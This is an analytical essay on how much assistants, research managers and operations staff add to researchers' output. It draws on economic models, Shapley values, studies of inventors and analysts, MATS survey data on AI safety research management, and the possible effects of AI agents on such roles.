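Similarly, Charles Jones (2007) argues in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* that when an economy's inputs depend on each other, a problem at any one link can reduce output substantially. In the last case above, hiring only an engineer who made the programs run 10% faster would be as useless as hiring only the assistant, because the researcher would have no time for an eleventh experiment. Hiring both would raise output by 10%.

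Real limits are usually less strict. A researcher short of computing power can use the extra hours to choose experiments more carefully, so the gain is smaller but not zero.

If a researcher is short of good ideas rather than time, the hours an assistant frees may go to second-rate projects. A researcher with three good ideas a year and enough time for all of them gains little from an assistant who handles email, unless they use the free hours to read and think and come up with a fourth. A colleague who gives good criticism may be more useful.

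Money was not the limit in Bostrom's case, but where it is, the assistant's salary has to come out of other spending. If a laboratory's output is proportional to its research budget, spending 8% of that budget on an assistant reduces output by 8%. An assistant who then raises the remaining output by 9.5% leaves the laboratory less than 1% better off (0.92 × 1.095 = 1.007). Someone who wins new grants would help such a laboratory more.

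### Who would otherwise have the job

So far the comparison has been with an empty post. Suppose the next candidate would raise the researcher's output by a share g′. By taking the job, the helper then makes a difference of

(g − g′)A

| Job | A | g | g′ | Against an empty post | Against the next candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to a star, excellent applicants | 10 | 10% | 9.5% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
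| Assistant to a star, mixed applicants | 10 | 10% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Assistant to an ordinary researcher, no other applicants | 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the star's job attracts excellent applicants, the helper makes twice as much difference by working for the ordinary researcher. This may be fairly common, because famous researchers probably attract more and better applicants, making g′ rise with A.

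The difference is close to zero when the work is easy to learn, many people want to do it and the employer can tell which applicants are good. Oettl's small estimate for the loss of technical help is consistent with such a job. The difference can be large when the job needs an unusual mix of skills or the employer cannot judge applicants.

A helper's contribution also depends on how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If an equally good replacement would have started six months later, a helper who stays four years adds half a year's help, one eighth of what a comparison with an empty post would give. A full calculation also adds what the replacement contributes elsewhere and subtracts what the helper would have contributed in the job they gave up.

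A helper also may not know who will become a star. Suppose one of ten promising researchers will produce 10 units of output and the others 1 each, but nobody can tell which one. The average is 1.9, so a helper who picks a researcher at random and raises their output by 10% can expect to add 0.19 compared with leaving the post empty. To add close to 1.0, the helper has to recognise the star in advance, or join after the star is already famous and has plenty of applicants.

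### Marginal contributions and shares of credit

Suppose a star produces 10 units alone, a helper produces nothing alone, and together they produce 11. Without the helper, output falls from 11 to 10, so the helper's marginal contribution is 1. Without the star, it falls from 11 to 0, so the star's marginal contribution is 11. These contributions add up to 12, one more than the total output, because the unit that requires both people is counted twice.

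The double counting gets worse as more people become essential. When a project worth 10 needs all five of its members to succeed, each has a marginal contribution of 10, and the five contributions add up to 50.

The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the total without counting anything twice. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every possible order in which people could join.

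| Order of joining | Star adds | Helper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Star, then helper | 10 | 1 |
| Helper, then star | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The values always add up to the total, here 11. In the project with five essential people, each would get 2.

The marginal contribution, measured relative to whoever would otherwise take the job, is the right number for a career choice. Suppose nobody else would take the job, and the helper could instead produce 0.7 units through independent research. A helper who compared those 0.7 units with a Shapley value of 0.5 would choose independent research, and total output would be 10.7 instead of 11.

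Shapley values are better suited than marginal contributions to giving praise or dividing a prize or bonus. Suppose the star has two interchangeable assistants, and either of them alone would raise output from 10 to 11. Each has a marginal contribution of zero because the other would do the work anyway, but it would be odd to give neither any credit. The three people can join in six possible orders, and each assistant adds 1 only in the order where they join right after the star and before the other assistant. Each assistant therefore has a Shapley value of 1/6, and the star gets the remaining 10⅔.

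An ordinary salary depends on how scarce the helper's skills are and what other employers offer, so it may be well above or below the Shapley value. Calculating Shapley values requires knowing what every possible combination of people would have produced, which nobody can observe in a real laboratory.

The 80,000 Hours claim that an assistant who adds 10% has a tenth of the researcher's impact is correct if impact means added output, since the assistant adds 1 to the star's 10. But a tenth is too high as a share of credit, because the assistant's Shapley value is 0.5 out of 11, or less than 5%.

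### Inventors who lose a partner

A good test of the two models would remove the same helper from researchers of different ability and see whether the stronger researchers lose more. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, come fairly close to this. They linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor with the same birth year and the same number of patent applications by the year of the death. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

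Jaravel and colleagues found that eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. Averaged over all the years after the death, their number of patents fell by about 9%, but by only 3% when the researchers left out patents with the dead inventor, so most of the drop in the number of patents came from the end of joint work.

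Inventors at the dead inventor's firm who had never shared a patent with that person lost nothing, and in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees they patented slightly more. The dead inventor may still have helped them. Jaravel and colleagues note that coworkers may strongly complement each other's work and a death may still have no effect, because the firm can replace the person. In the notation above, g may be large while g − g′ is zero.

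To see which survivors lost the most, the study divided both the dead inventors and the survivors into quarters by their earnings three years before the death. The table gives the average change in a survivor's yearly earnings.

| Dead inventor's earnings | Survivor in the lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −$2,652 | −$1,301 | +$1,298 | +$902 |
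| Second quarter | −$3,573 | −$2,798 | −$810 | −$1,308 |
| Third quarter | −$5,656 | −$4,151 | −$3,243 | −$2,939 |
| Highest quarter | −$6,566 | −$5,132 | −$4,853 | −$7,037 |

The top row is the most relevant to helpers because it covers people who lost a low-earning partner. If the loss were proportional to the survivor's ability, it would grow from left to right, but it doesn't. The highest earners gained $902, with a standard error of $1,081, so a loss of more than about $1,200 is unlikely. People in this group earned at least about $173,000, according to the percentiles in Jaravel, Petkova and Bell's *Online Appendix to "Team-Specific Capital and Innovation"* (2017), so $1,200 is less than 1% of their earnings.

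Losing a high-earning partner cost people in the lowest quarter of earners $6,566 and people in the highest quarter $7,037. That is more than 7% of earnings for anyone in the lowest quarter, who earned less than about $89,000, and about 4% or less for anyone in the highest. The nearly equal dollar losses look more like the additive model.

The same table also offers weak evidence for the multiplicative model. Losing a partner from the highest quarter rather than the lowest cost the lowest-earning survivors an extra $3,914 and the highest-earning survivors an extra $7,939. So a partner's quality may have mattered about twice as much to the highest earners, as O-ring theory would predict. But the gap between these two figures is smaller than its standard error, which is about $5,100 if the four estimates behind them are independent. The table's figure of $7,037 is also a little suspicious,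 because it appears again, to the dollar, in the appendix's version of the table, which sorts people by citations instead of earnings.

Jaravel and colleagues found very similar results when they compared survivors who had lost the same inventor, so differences in how helpful the dead inventors had been don't fully explain the pattern in the table.

The study therefore does not show that the loss is proportional to the survivor's ability, but it is only a loose test of support work. Earnings respond only weakly to output, as the gap between the 4% and the 15% suggests. A low-paid co-inventor may be a young person with an excellent idea, and an assistant who never contributed to an invention would not be listed on the patent.

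Co-inventors lost more when the inventor who died had been cited more. After the death of someone in the top 2% for citations, they lost $12,237 a year, compared with an average of $3,873 in the whole sample, and their citation-weighted patents fell by about 16% instead of 9%. These losses probably grew less than in proportion to the dead inventor's citations, since one in ten of the dead inventors had more than three times the average number, and the top 2% presumably had many more.

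The findings on replacement are more useful for choosing a career. The loss roughly doubled if the two inventors had first applied for a patent together four years earlier. Survivors who worked near many inventors in the same specialty found new partners sooner, but their earnings and patents fell just as much. A replacement may arrive quickly and still need years to become as useful as the old partner. If the same is true of assistants, someone who takes a job may make little difference at first but could do real damage by leaving after five years. Jaravel and colleagues caution that these comparisons between kinds of team are not causal, since people who stay together longer may differ in other ways.

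### Star analysts who move with or without their team

Star stock analysts who change employers provide a test of how a team affects a star's performance, because some take their team with them and others don't. They usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, so little changes except their firm and colleagues.

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) describes a study of 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. An analyst counted as a star if they had ranked among the best four in their industry in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of professional investors. Fewer than 5% of analysts were ranked. Stars' performance fell by about 20% on average after they changed employers, and it had not recovered five years later.

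Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that performance declined most among stars who moved alone or to a less capable firm. Stars who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, and those who moved with teammates had no significant decline in either the short or the long term.

An analyst who had left Merrill Lynch told Groysberg and colleagues about struggling for three days to get information that an assistant there could have found in under an hour. Good support can apparently save a star a lot of time. But the teams that moved also included other research analysts, salespeople and traders, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from assistants.

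No one assigned analysts to move alone or in groups, either. A star who can persuade a new employer to hire five colleagues too may already be in a stronger position, and may get a bigger budget and a warmer welcome. The decline could also be partly a return to normal after an unusually good year, since banks like to hire analysts who have just done well. That would not explain why the decline depended on the new firm's capabilities, unless weaker firms were more likely to hire analysts at their peak.

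The 20% decline doesn't show that the loss is proportional to ability either, because it is an average for stars only, with no figures for ordinary analysts who lost their teams. It would support the multiplicative model if ordinary analysts also lost 20%, and the additive model if they lost as many points on the investors' scale as the stars did.

A star's performance after a move seems to depend a good deal on what the new employer can offer. In *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, Groysberg and Lee (2009) found that analysts who joined a firm to strengthen an existing activity had only a short-term drop in performance. Those who joined to start a new activity had a lasting drop, though bringing colleagues could limit it. A firm that already works in the area probably has suitable support staff, so the star can replace the old team more easily.

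Bankruptcies offer a slightly better comparison, because the inventors at a failing firm do not choose when it closes. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Team inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. But staying together was still a choice, and the teams that worked best were presumably the most likely to do so.

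## Whether enabling roles in AI safety share in top researchers' impact

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing what they can do, studying how they work inside and finding ways to keep them under human control. People in the field often say that good managers and operations staff multiply what researchers achieve. The best figures come from MATS, a training programme, where the median researcher guessed that a research manager had helped them get 10% more done. Nobody seems to have compared similar teams with and without such a manager, and the 10% figure does not show how much better a manager is than the applicant who would have been hired instead.

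### What people in enabling roles do

MATS pairs junior researchers, whom it calls scholars, with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley, California. Many scholars then continue their projects in London. *About my Job* describes Holmes's work there as a research manager in 2025. Holmes met each scholar for half an hour a week and spent roughly another hour per scholar on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, tidying meeting notes for the mentor and helping with grant applications. The mentors provided most of the scientific supervision. Holmes, who had spent ten years in technology jobs in finance, found that asking useful questions about a project didn't always require a deep technical understanding of it.

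Research managers may do a lot of other work. Holmes organised talks, set up a catering system, looked for office space and supervised other research managers, which left less than half the week for managing research directly.

Operations staff handle whatever an organisation needs to function. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026), an advertisement for the second operations job at a research organisation with 15 staff, lists finance, human resources, office management, IT, compliance and events. A director of operations has a broader job, which at GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI, also includes overseeing recruitment. Yearly applications for GovAI's seasonal fellowship have grown from about 500 to more than 15,000 in three years, according to GovAI's *Director of Operations*.

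A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive. Some sit in on most of the leader's meetings and manage the leader's inbox, while others take over a whole area, such as a hiring round. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes one chief of staff who thought most of the job's value came from giving the chief executive time for more urgent strategic questions. 80,000 Hours makes the same argument for executive assistants.

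Engineers are a borderline case. At the leading AI companies, some of them turn safety research into working products, which might mean reducing a model's harmful answers without making it worse at writing code. Others build the software that researchers need for experiments. Their work is often part of the research, so they may be listed as authors when an operations manager would not be. Research managers are occasionally authors too. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, co-authored one of his scholars' papers.

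### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS used to offer its scholars optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers. The coaches did not usually meet the mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody outside the team saw all its problems. In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London tried a different arrangement with the scholars mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher known for running experiments quickly and choosing them well.

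The coordinator met each of Perez's scholars every week, whether or not they had asked for help. According to MATS's report on the programme, the coordinator asked scholars how their project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing power they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The coordinator summarised the answers in a weekly report for him. Perez said these notes added "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins with scholars, and that he wished they had started sooner.

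The reports may have been useful partly because scholars do not tell their mentors everything. A mentor's opinion affects whether a scholar can stay in the programme or get a grant, so admitting to being stuck is risky. Another mentor told MATS that doubts and dissatisfaction had come up in the manager's meetings that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. A third mentor switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback the manager passed on.

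Perez's praise is one satisfied person's opinion, with no comparison group. But he had used the service himself, and MATS was convinced enough to offer research management to most of its next cohort.

### What scholars and mentors reported

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and about 20 mentors. At the end, it asked them how much research management had helped. The last row of the table gives the size of grant they would have valued as much as the help.

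| | Scholars, median | Scholars, average | Mentors, median | Mentors, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Productive hours gained in ten weeks | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Equivalent grant | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

Fifty-six scholars completed the survey. Dividing the mentors' combined answers by their averages suggests that only about 15 mentors answered these questions. The averages are above the medians because a few people reported much larger benefits than the rest.

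The scholars' two answers can both be right only if most of the gain came from using the same hours better, for example by dropping an unpromising experiment early. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so the median answer of 10 hours is 2.5% of the programme, but the median scholar also reported a 10% gain. Similarly, the average answer of 21 hours is about 5% of the programme, but the average reported gain was 14%.

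Holmes's description of the job supports the same conclusion. A manager who spends an hour and a half per scholar each week spends 15 hours on each scholar over ten weeks, while the median scholar gained 10. If saving scholars' time were the only benefit, managers would typically spend more time than they saved.

The scholars' dollar valuations also fit the 10% figure better than the 10-hour figure. Scholars received $30 an hour, or about $12,000 for the ten weeks. A tenth of that is $1,200, close to the median valuation of $1,000, while ten hours' pay would be $300. This is a weak check, because people may have based both answers on the same general impression.

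Some scholars did describe better direction. One said that the manager had encouraged them to think about why their research mattered, and that it was useful to go over each week's results and next steps. This help resembles the advice and criticism that Oettl found hard to replace. But other scholars valued emotional support or help with setting up cloud computing, and an experienced researcher who worked alone thought that most of the meetings had not been a good use of time.

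The mentors' 10% is harder to interpret. MATS asked how much research management had changed what they accomplished "during MATS", which could mean all their research in those ten weeks or only their work with scholars. For a mentor who works full time, four hours is 1% of their working time over ten weeks. But scholars reported that the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, so a mentor with three scholars would spend about 60 hours over the programme. Four hours is about 7% of that, which is closer to 10%. So the mentors may have meant that their mentoring went 10% better, which is much less than a 10% rise in everything they produced.

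The identical medians for scholars and mentors are consistent with the multiplicative model, in which a helper adds the same percentage to anyone's work, but they may also reflect people choosing 10% as a round number when they had to guess. A better test would compare the percentages reported by the most productive mentors with those reported by other mentors, but MATS did not publish that comparison.

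Without the managers, mentors would still have provided some of the same help. All the mentors thought they could have provided some of it, but when MATS asked whether they would have spent the time, 57% said "probably not", 36% said "probably yes" and 7% said "almost certainly yes". The managers mainly saved time for the mentors who would have stepped in. Among the scholars, 7% thought their mentor would have stepped in and done a better job than the manager.

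### Was it worth the cost?

There are about three scholars per mentor, so a manager who looks after six scholars also works with two mentors. At the average valuations in the survey, the manager's help would be worth about $22,000 to them over ten weeks (6 × $1,711 + 2 × $5,900). Kairos, another organisation that trains people for AI safety work, offered salaries for generalist jobs in 2026 that come to between $20,000 and $28,000 for ten weeks, and up to $38,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. So the value that scholars and mentors place on the help would roughly cover a manager's pay, though not at the top of the range.

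This comparison is crude because it sets 2026 salaries against valuations from two years earlier and ignores managers' other work. More importantly, a scholar's willingness to give up a grant measures only what the help was worth to the scholar. If the research reduces the risk of a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to other people.

In a later post advertising for research managers, MATS reports that scholars on average estimated that they got 18% more done because of research management. The comparable earlier figure is the average of 14%, not the median of 10%. The managers may have improved, but a different group of scholars could also have given different answers.

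In the same post, Filan calculates that a manager with about six scholars adds roughly as much as one more average scholar would, since 6 × 18% is 108%. He says that taking the numbers at face value is "plausible but not obvious". Using the earlier average would give 84% of a scholar. The average is the right figure for calculating this total, but a few people can heavily affect it. A former scholar commented under the post that their manager had raised their productivity by more than 100%. If one scholar in six gained 100% and the others gained 2% each, the average would be about 18%.

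### An illustration with a star mentor

The following calculation applies the multiplicative model from the previous section to a research manager who works with one star mentor. One unit is what an average researcher produces in the same period. The mentor's 10 units, the next candidate's 7% and the share of supervised work are all invented for illustration.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Difference the manager makes |
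|---|---|---|
| The 10% applies to all the mentor's work, and the post would otherwise be empty | 10 × 10% | 1.0 |
| The post would be empty half the time, then go to a candidate who adds 7% | half of 1.0 + half of 0.3 | 0.65 |
| That candidate would start immediately | 10 × (10% − 7%) | 0.3 |
| In addition, the help affects only the third of the mentor's output that comes from supervised projects | 10 × ⅓ × 3% | 0.1 |
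| The mentor only gains 4 hours in 400, and the post would otherwise be empty | 10 × 1% | 0.1 |
| The next candidate would have saved the mentor 2.8 of those hours | 10 × 0.3% | 0.03 |

The largest result is more than thirty times the smallest, though none of the assumptions is absurd. The manager adds as much as an average researcher produces in the first row and almost nothing in the last, even though the mentor is equally productive in both and may be equally grateful.

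The manager also helps the scholars. Suppose there are six, each producing half a unit and getting 14% more done with the manager's help. Their combined gain is 0.42 units compared with leaving the post empty, or about 0.13 if the next candidate would have helped them 70% as much. In the less favourable rows of the table, this is more than the manager adds through the star. So much of a research manager's value may come from helping many junior researchers, and less from helping the star than the usual argument suggests. The two amounts can't simply be added, though, because a paper by a scholar and a mentor would be counted twice.

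Research managers may also benefit from a mentor's ability if they save the mentor enough time to take on more scholars. This probably happened rarely in winter 2023–24, because MATS did not have enough money to give most mentors as many scholars as they wanted. As money becomes easier to get, mentors' time replaces funding as the limit on the number of scholars, and a manager who saves some of that time becomes more valuable.

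A person choosing between research and management also has to consider who would take the research post if they didn't. If they would be an average researcher producing 1 unit and the next applicant would produce 0.9, their taking the post adds only 0.1, and management is the better choice in the first three rows. A gap that small may be realistic for junior posts, since MATS describes the scholars it only just rejects as "generally quite talented". But if they would be an exceptional researcher producing 5 units and the next applicant would produce 1, research is the better choice in every row.

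### The evidence that managers and operators are scarce

The shortage matters because it determines how good the next candidate is and how long a post would stay empty. Nearly all the evidence comes from asking people who hire.

In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. The resulting article, by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, divides people into three types. "Connectors" link theory to experiments and start new lines of research, "Iterators" run experiments quickly and well, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects or communicate. The article calls an Amplifier's impact "multiplicative".

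Demand for Amplifiers depended on organisation size. Organisations with fewer than ten staff had little need for them, because the founders could usually do the managing. As organisations approached about 20 staff, they developed a strong need for managers of projects, people and research, and those with 10 to 30 staff ranked Amplifiers above Iterators.

By the end of 2025, MATS had interviewed 23 more hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported growing demand for Amplifiers, particularly to manage projects that involve several organisations and to turn technical work into policy. MATS calls the result a summary of impressions and not a quantitative study. When a commenter asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, the newer report's author replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed useful.

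In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* said research management was a substantial bottleneck because the job requires both management experience and some familiarity with AI safety research, and people who care about the subject usually want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours later added that in two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts.

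Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support AI safety researchers, make the most specific claim about applicants in an April 2026 article. Based on their own hiring and reports from other organisations, they write that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They count over 20 research fellowships, which they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 places.

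BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026) supports only part of this. Hiring managers told BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, that they most needed people who could lead work independently. BlueDot's examples include leads in engineering, research, communications and policy, but not operations, so the shortage may be mainly of experienced people in any role.

### Who is making the claim

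These sources are less independent than they look, because Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, co-wrote the 2024 article, advised on the 2025 interviews and was the main source for what 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) collected about three years of posts on hiring in the field and warns that they come largely from a few people and organisations, especially Kidd and MATS. Kidd also gave feedback on that review.

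Most of these organisations have something to gain from the claim. MATS employs research managers and was recruiting more of them. Kairos and Constellation used their article to announce a residency for generalists, BlueDot ended its article by recommending its own course, and 80,000 Hours offers career advice and runs a job board. The claim may still be true, since an organisation that can't fill its posts is the first to know, and may start a training programme because of it. But several reports of a shortage are weaker evidence when they trace back to the same person.

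Salaries are partial evidence of which roles employers value most, since employers normally raise pay for people they badly need. According to Zurek, technical jobs typically pay better than field-building jobs, and leading an organisation often pays no more than technical research. This counts somewhat against the idea that employers value an additional manager more than an additional researcher. It is not decisive, because researchers may have better-paid offers from AI companies, and a higher salary won't quickly produce applicants who already know the field.

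### Reasons to doubt the shortage

In the 2024 interviews, safety teams at the companies that build the most advanced models put Iterators first, because the teams had a long backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also preferred Iterators. A claim about whom the whole field wants to hire can therefore be wrong for many of the places where its most productive researchers work.

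The same interviews give a reason to doubt that candidates differ greatly. yams and colleagues write that good Amplifiers are in good supply outside AI safety, and that organisations often succeed in hiring people who have had little contact with the field. If so, an organisation that can't find a manager may just need to search more widely. But they also report that too few such people were entering the field to meet demand, despite the supply elsewhere.

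Kairos and Constellation try to explain this by separating "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as running programmes and managing talent. For hard ops, an experienced professional with no knowledge of AI safety is usually good enough. For soft ops, they think staff need to understand the field well enough to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. By this reasoning, an accountant at an AI safety organisation is fairly easy to replace and a programme manager isn't, even if both do excellent work.

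In the late 2025 interviews, the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. A research manager can relieve this a little by taking over coaching and progress checks, but can't usually tell a scholar whether an experiment is worth running. Of the mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects. This makes the time research managers save mentors valuable, but a person who could become a mentor might do more good as one.

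Many people are also applying. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a 2025 post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which includes many people who work on AI safety, disputes the advice to apply even if you don't meet the criteria. Its author jokes that an employer's "inbox will be full by lunch". Kairos and Constellation mention hundreds of applications, which is consistent with this complaint. Suitable people can still be scarce when many applicants are disappointed.

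How much a particular applicant adds depends heavily on how many other candidates are qualified. The only qualified applicant may save a post from staying empty for months, whereas one of five may be only slightly better than the runner-up, as in the less favourable rows of the illustration. Employers may also misjudge who is qualified. If they reject capable outsiders for not knowing the field's arguments, the next candidate is better than they think.

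The shortage may already be easing. In the second half of 2026, Kairos (2026) reported a "major redirection" of effort towards training generalists since its April article. MATS had decided to start a track for founders and people who build up the field, others were piloting new programmes, and more people were moving from research into generalist work. Kairos was still recruiting for ten jobs, including a research manager. Someone who trains for a year because managers are scarce today may then face many more qualified competitors.

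### What changes when AI agents do part of the work

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are taking over work from both researchers and their helpers. In the late 2025 interviews, safety teams at AI companies were moving towards agents that write entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with good judgement who could direct AI systems.

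People who hire managers tend to think that AI automation makes managers more valuable. 80,000 Hours expects organisations to rely increasingly on experienced managers who can check what AI produces, teach others to use it and coordinate teams of humans and AIs. Kairos and Constellation consider it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work. These are predictions, and some come from people whose own jobs would become more valuable if they were right. The 2025 interviews differ slightly, in that a majority of technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI ran more of the experiments.

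Agents are also taking over administration. A Kairos training programme received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says this growth has forced it to automate large parts of its operations and screening. Over the same year, it grew from three people to 12, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of December and was setting up a proper operations team.

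Kairos's growth shows that an organisation can automate a lot of its administration and still hire more people, but not that automation has no effect on the number of jobs. Kairos had just received $50 million for two years and was starting several new programmes. It might have needed even more staff without the automation. Forethought was also still advertising in August 2026 for operations staff to do the kind of work that software can partly take over.

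Zurek reported in spring 2026 that people who run training programmes were usually very sceptical about letting AI review CVs, except to reject obviously unsuitable applicants. Employers still want staff who can use AI tools. MATS's advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) asks applicants to do parts of the selection process without AI, so that MATS can judge their basic ability, but encourages them to use AI tools in the later stages.

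In the illustration, AI agents raise the mentor's output but shrink the manager's advantage over the next candidate, because anyone can use them to schedule meetings or summarise notes. If agents halve that advantage, from 3 percentage points to 1.5, and triple the mentor's output, from 10 units to 30, the manager's contribution rises from 0.3 units to 0.45. If they raise the mentor's output by only half, to 15, the contribution falls to 0.225. A manager's contribution grows only if the value of the researcher's work rises faster than the manager's advantage shrinks.

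How much a research manager adds also depends on which part of the job limits the research. When agents can run experiments overnight, a team may have more results than it can check. A manager then adds little by keeping the experiments on schedule, but may add a great deal by noticing that the results don't answer the original question. Noticing this requires research experience, and 40% of the mentors with a research manager in winter 2023–24 already wanted their manager to have more of it. MATS's 2026 job description, *Research Manager*, includes giving feedback on papers and possibly joining the research team in a supporting role, which is closer to research than the questions in the original pilot.

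An agent could produce the weekly reports for Perez at almost no cost by sending scholars the same four questions, combining their answers and delivering a summary to the mentor, but scholars might not give it the same answers. They told MATS that they valued having someone they could safely talk to about their doubts, and a scholar who hides a problem from a mentor may also leave it out of an automatic report that the mentor will read. If scholars turn out to be just as open with software, much of what made the pilot useful will no longer need a research manager.
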